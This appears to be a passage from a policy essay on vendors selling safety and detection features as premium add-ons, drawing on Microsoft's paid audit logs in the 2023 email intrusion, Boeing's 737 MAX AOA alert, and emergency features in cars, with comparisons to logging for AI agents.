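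The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual entries in a log of who had opened which emails. The department had that log only because it paid for Microsoft's G5 license, which included premium auditing. The department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft then found the other 21 victims.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no log other than the premium one that would have detected the intrusion. Without that log, the intrusion could have lasted much longer. The agencies urged organizations to turn on premium logging, but customers with cheaper licenses had to upgrade to follow this advice.

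In July 2023 Microsoft agreed to give standard customers the detailed email logs and more than 30 other types of record at no extra cost. It also doubled the default storage period for those customers to 180 days, according to *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Premium customers kept longer storage and extra analysis tools. According to CISA, the expanded logs became available after a six-month pilot to all US federal civilian agencies that used Microsoft's audit service, whatever their license.

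Government pressure contributed to the change. CIO Dive reported that lawmakers had publicly rebuked Microsoft for charging extra. The head of CISA said her agency had worked with the company on the logs for more than a year, so discussions began well before the intrusion. The Review Board later criticized charging for detailed security logs, writing that "this course of business should stop".

The case also shows a problem with selling detection to each customer separately. The State Department paid for the log, but 21 other organizations learned of their own intrusions because of it. When deciding whether to pay, each customer will normally consider only its own benefit, so customers as a group will buy too little detection.

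The comparison with agents holds best for audit logs. In both cases, the vendor has information about what happened inside its service and gives more of it to customers who pay more. But the State Department wasn't paying for autonomy, and the intrusion began with Microsoft's own security failures. The Review Board found several other ways Microsoft could have prevented or detected it. If an agent deletes a database, the cause may instead be the customer's instructions, and the customer will often notice without a premium log.

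### Boeing's optional indicator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The plane had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Reuters reported that bad data from one of these sensors was suspected of triggering flawed software that pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing had intended every MAX to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It also sold an optional indicator that displayed the angle itself.

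The 737 MAX's software mistakenly made the angle-of-attack (AOA) disagree alert depend on an optional AOA indicator. Only about a fifth of buyers had purchased the indicator, so the alert didn't work on about 80% of the planes, including the two that crashed. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reported that Boeing found the error in 2017 but did not tell airlines or the US aviation regulator, because it considered the alert unnecessary for safe flight.

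After the crashes, Boeing wrote in its defense that it "doesn't put a price on required safety features". Its statement, which Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement* reproduced, said that neither the alert nor the indicator had ever counted as a safety feature on commercial jets. A seller that decides which features are "required" can honestly promise not to charge for them and still charge for something that would help in an emergency. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* later announced that customers would not pay for either feature once they had the corrected software.

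Nobody deliberately decided to sell the alert separately, so this case is weaker evidence about pricing than the Microsoft case. It is also uncertain whether the alert would have saved either plane. The case is more useful as a warning about software plans. If a vendor's basic alerts depend on a premium dashboard, a coding mistake could turn them off for everyone on a cheaper plan. The people harmed may have no say in the purchase, like the airline passengers who didn't know which options their plane had.

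### Why vendors charge large customers more

Vendors reply that large companies need controls that small ones don't, and that the fees fund the development of those controls. Microsoft notes that customers differ in where they keep their logs, how they analyze them and how long they need them. A bank that must keep records for years costs more to serve than a shop that deletes them after six months. Boeing made a similar argument about the angle-of-attack indicator, saying that some airlines had asked for it to suit their own training and others didn't want it.

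A hypothetical one million Agent 365 licenses at the list price would bring Microsoft $180 million a year, which could pay for a lot of development. Microsoft could spend the money on anything, but a vendor that had to give away every control might build fewer of them, and its customers could end up with less protection overall.

Charging for protection also gives the vendor a reason to leave the basic version weaker, as with IBM's slow printer, described earlier. Whether a vendor is doing this depends partly on how much it would cost to extend a control to everyone. Microsoft decided to add more than 30 types of log for standard customers, which suggests that the cost was fairly low, although Microsoft did not publish it.

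The vendors' argument is most convincing for tools that are expensive to run or need trained security staff. It is less convincing for a basic record of what an agent did, because small businesses need that record too and the vendor's service already handles the information. US officials make roughly the same distinction. CISA wants technology companies to provide "high-quality audit logs to customers at no extra charge", while the Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that many customers will still need to buy more tools to analyze those logs.

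### Emergency features in cars

Carmakers generally make a similar distinction. They tend to include features that intervene in an emergency, such as automatic braking, in the price of the car, while many charge extra for continuous steering assistance. Since July 2024, EU law has required new cars to have automatic emergency braking and a system that corrects the steering when the car is about to drift out of its lane. In the United States, a 2024 rule gave carmakers until September 2029 to put automatic emergency braking on most new cars.

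This division fits the crash data reasonably well. IIHS found clear benefits from emergency features but little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. A buyer who declines Tesla's $99 subscription gives up convenience but probably not much protection. The same is true of the lane centering that Tesla stopped including in January 2026, which was a Level 2 feature rather than an emergency one.

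Expensive option packages can still affect safety through features other than automation. If the headlights in Nissan's premium package explain part of the Rogue's better crash record, drivers of the cheaper versions were less protected at night because they lacked those headlights.
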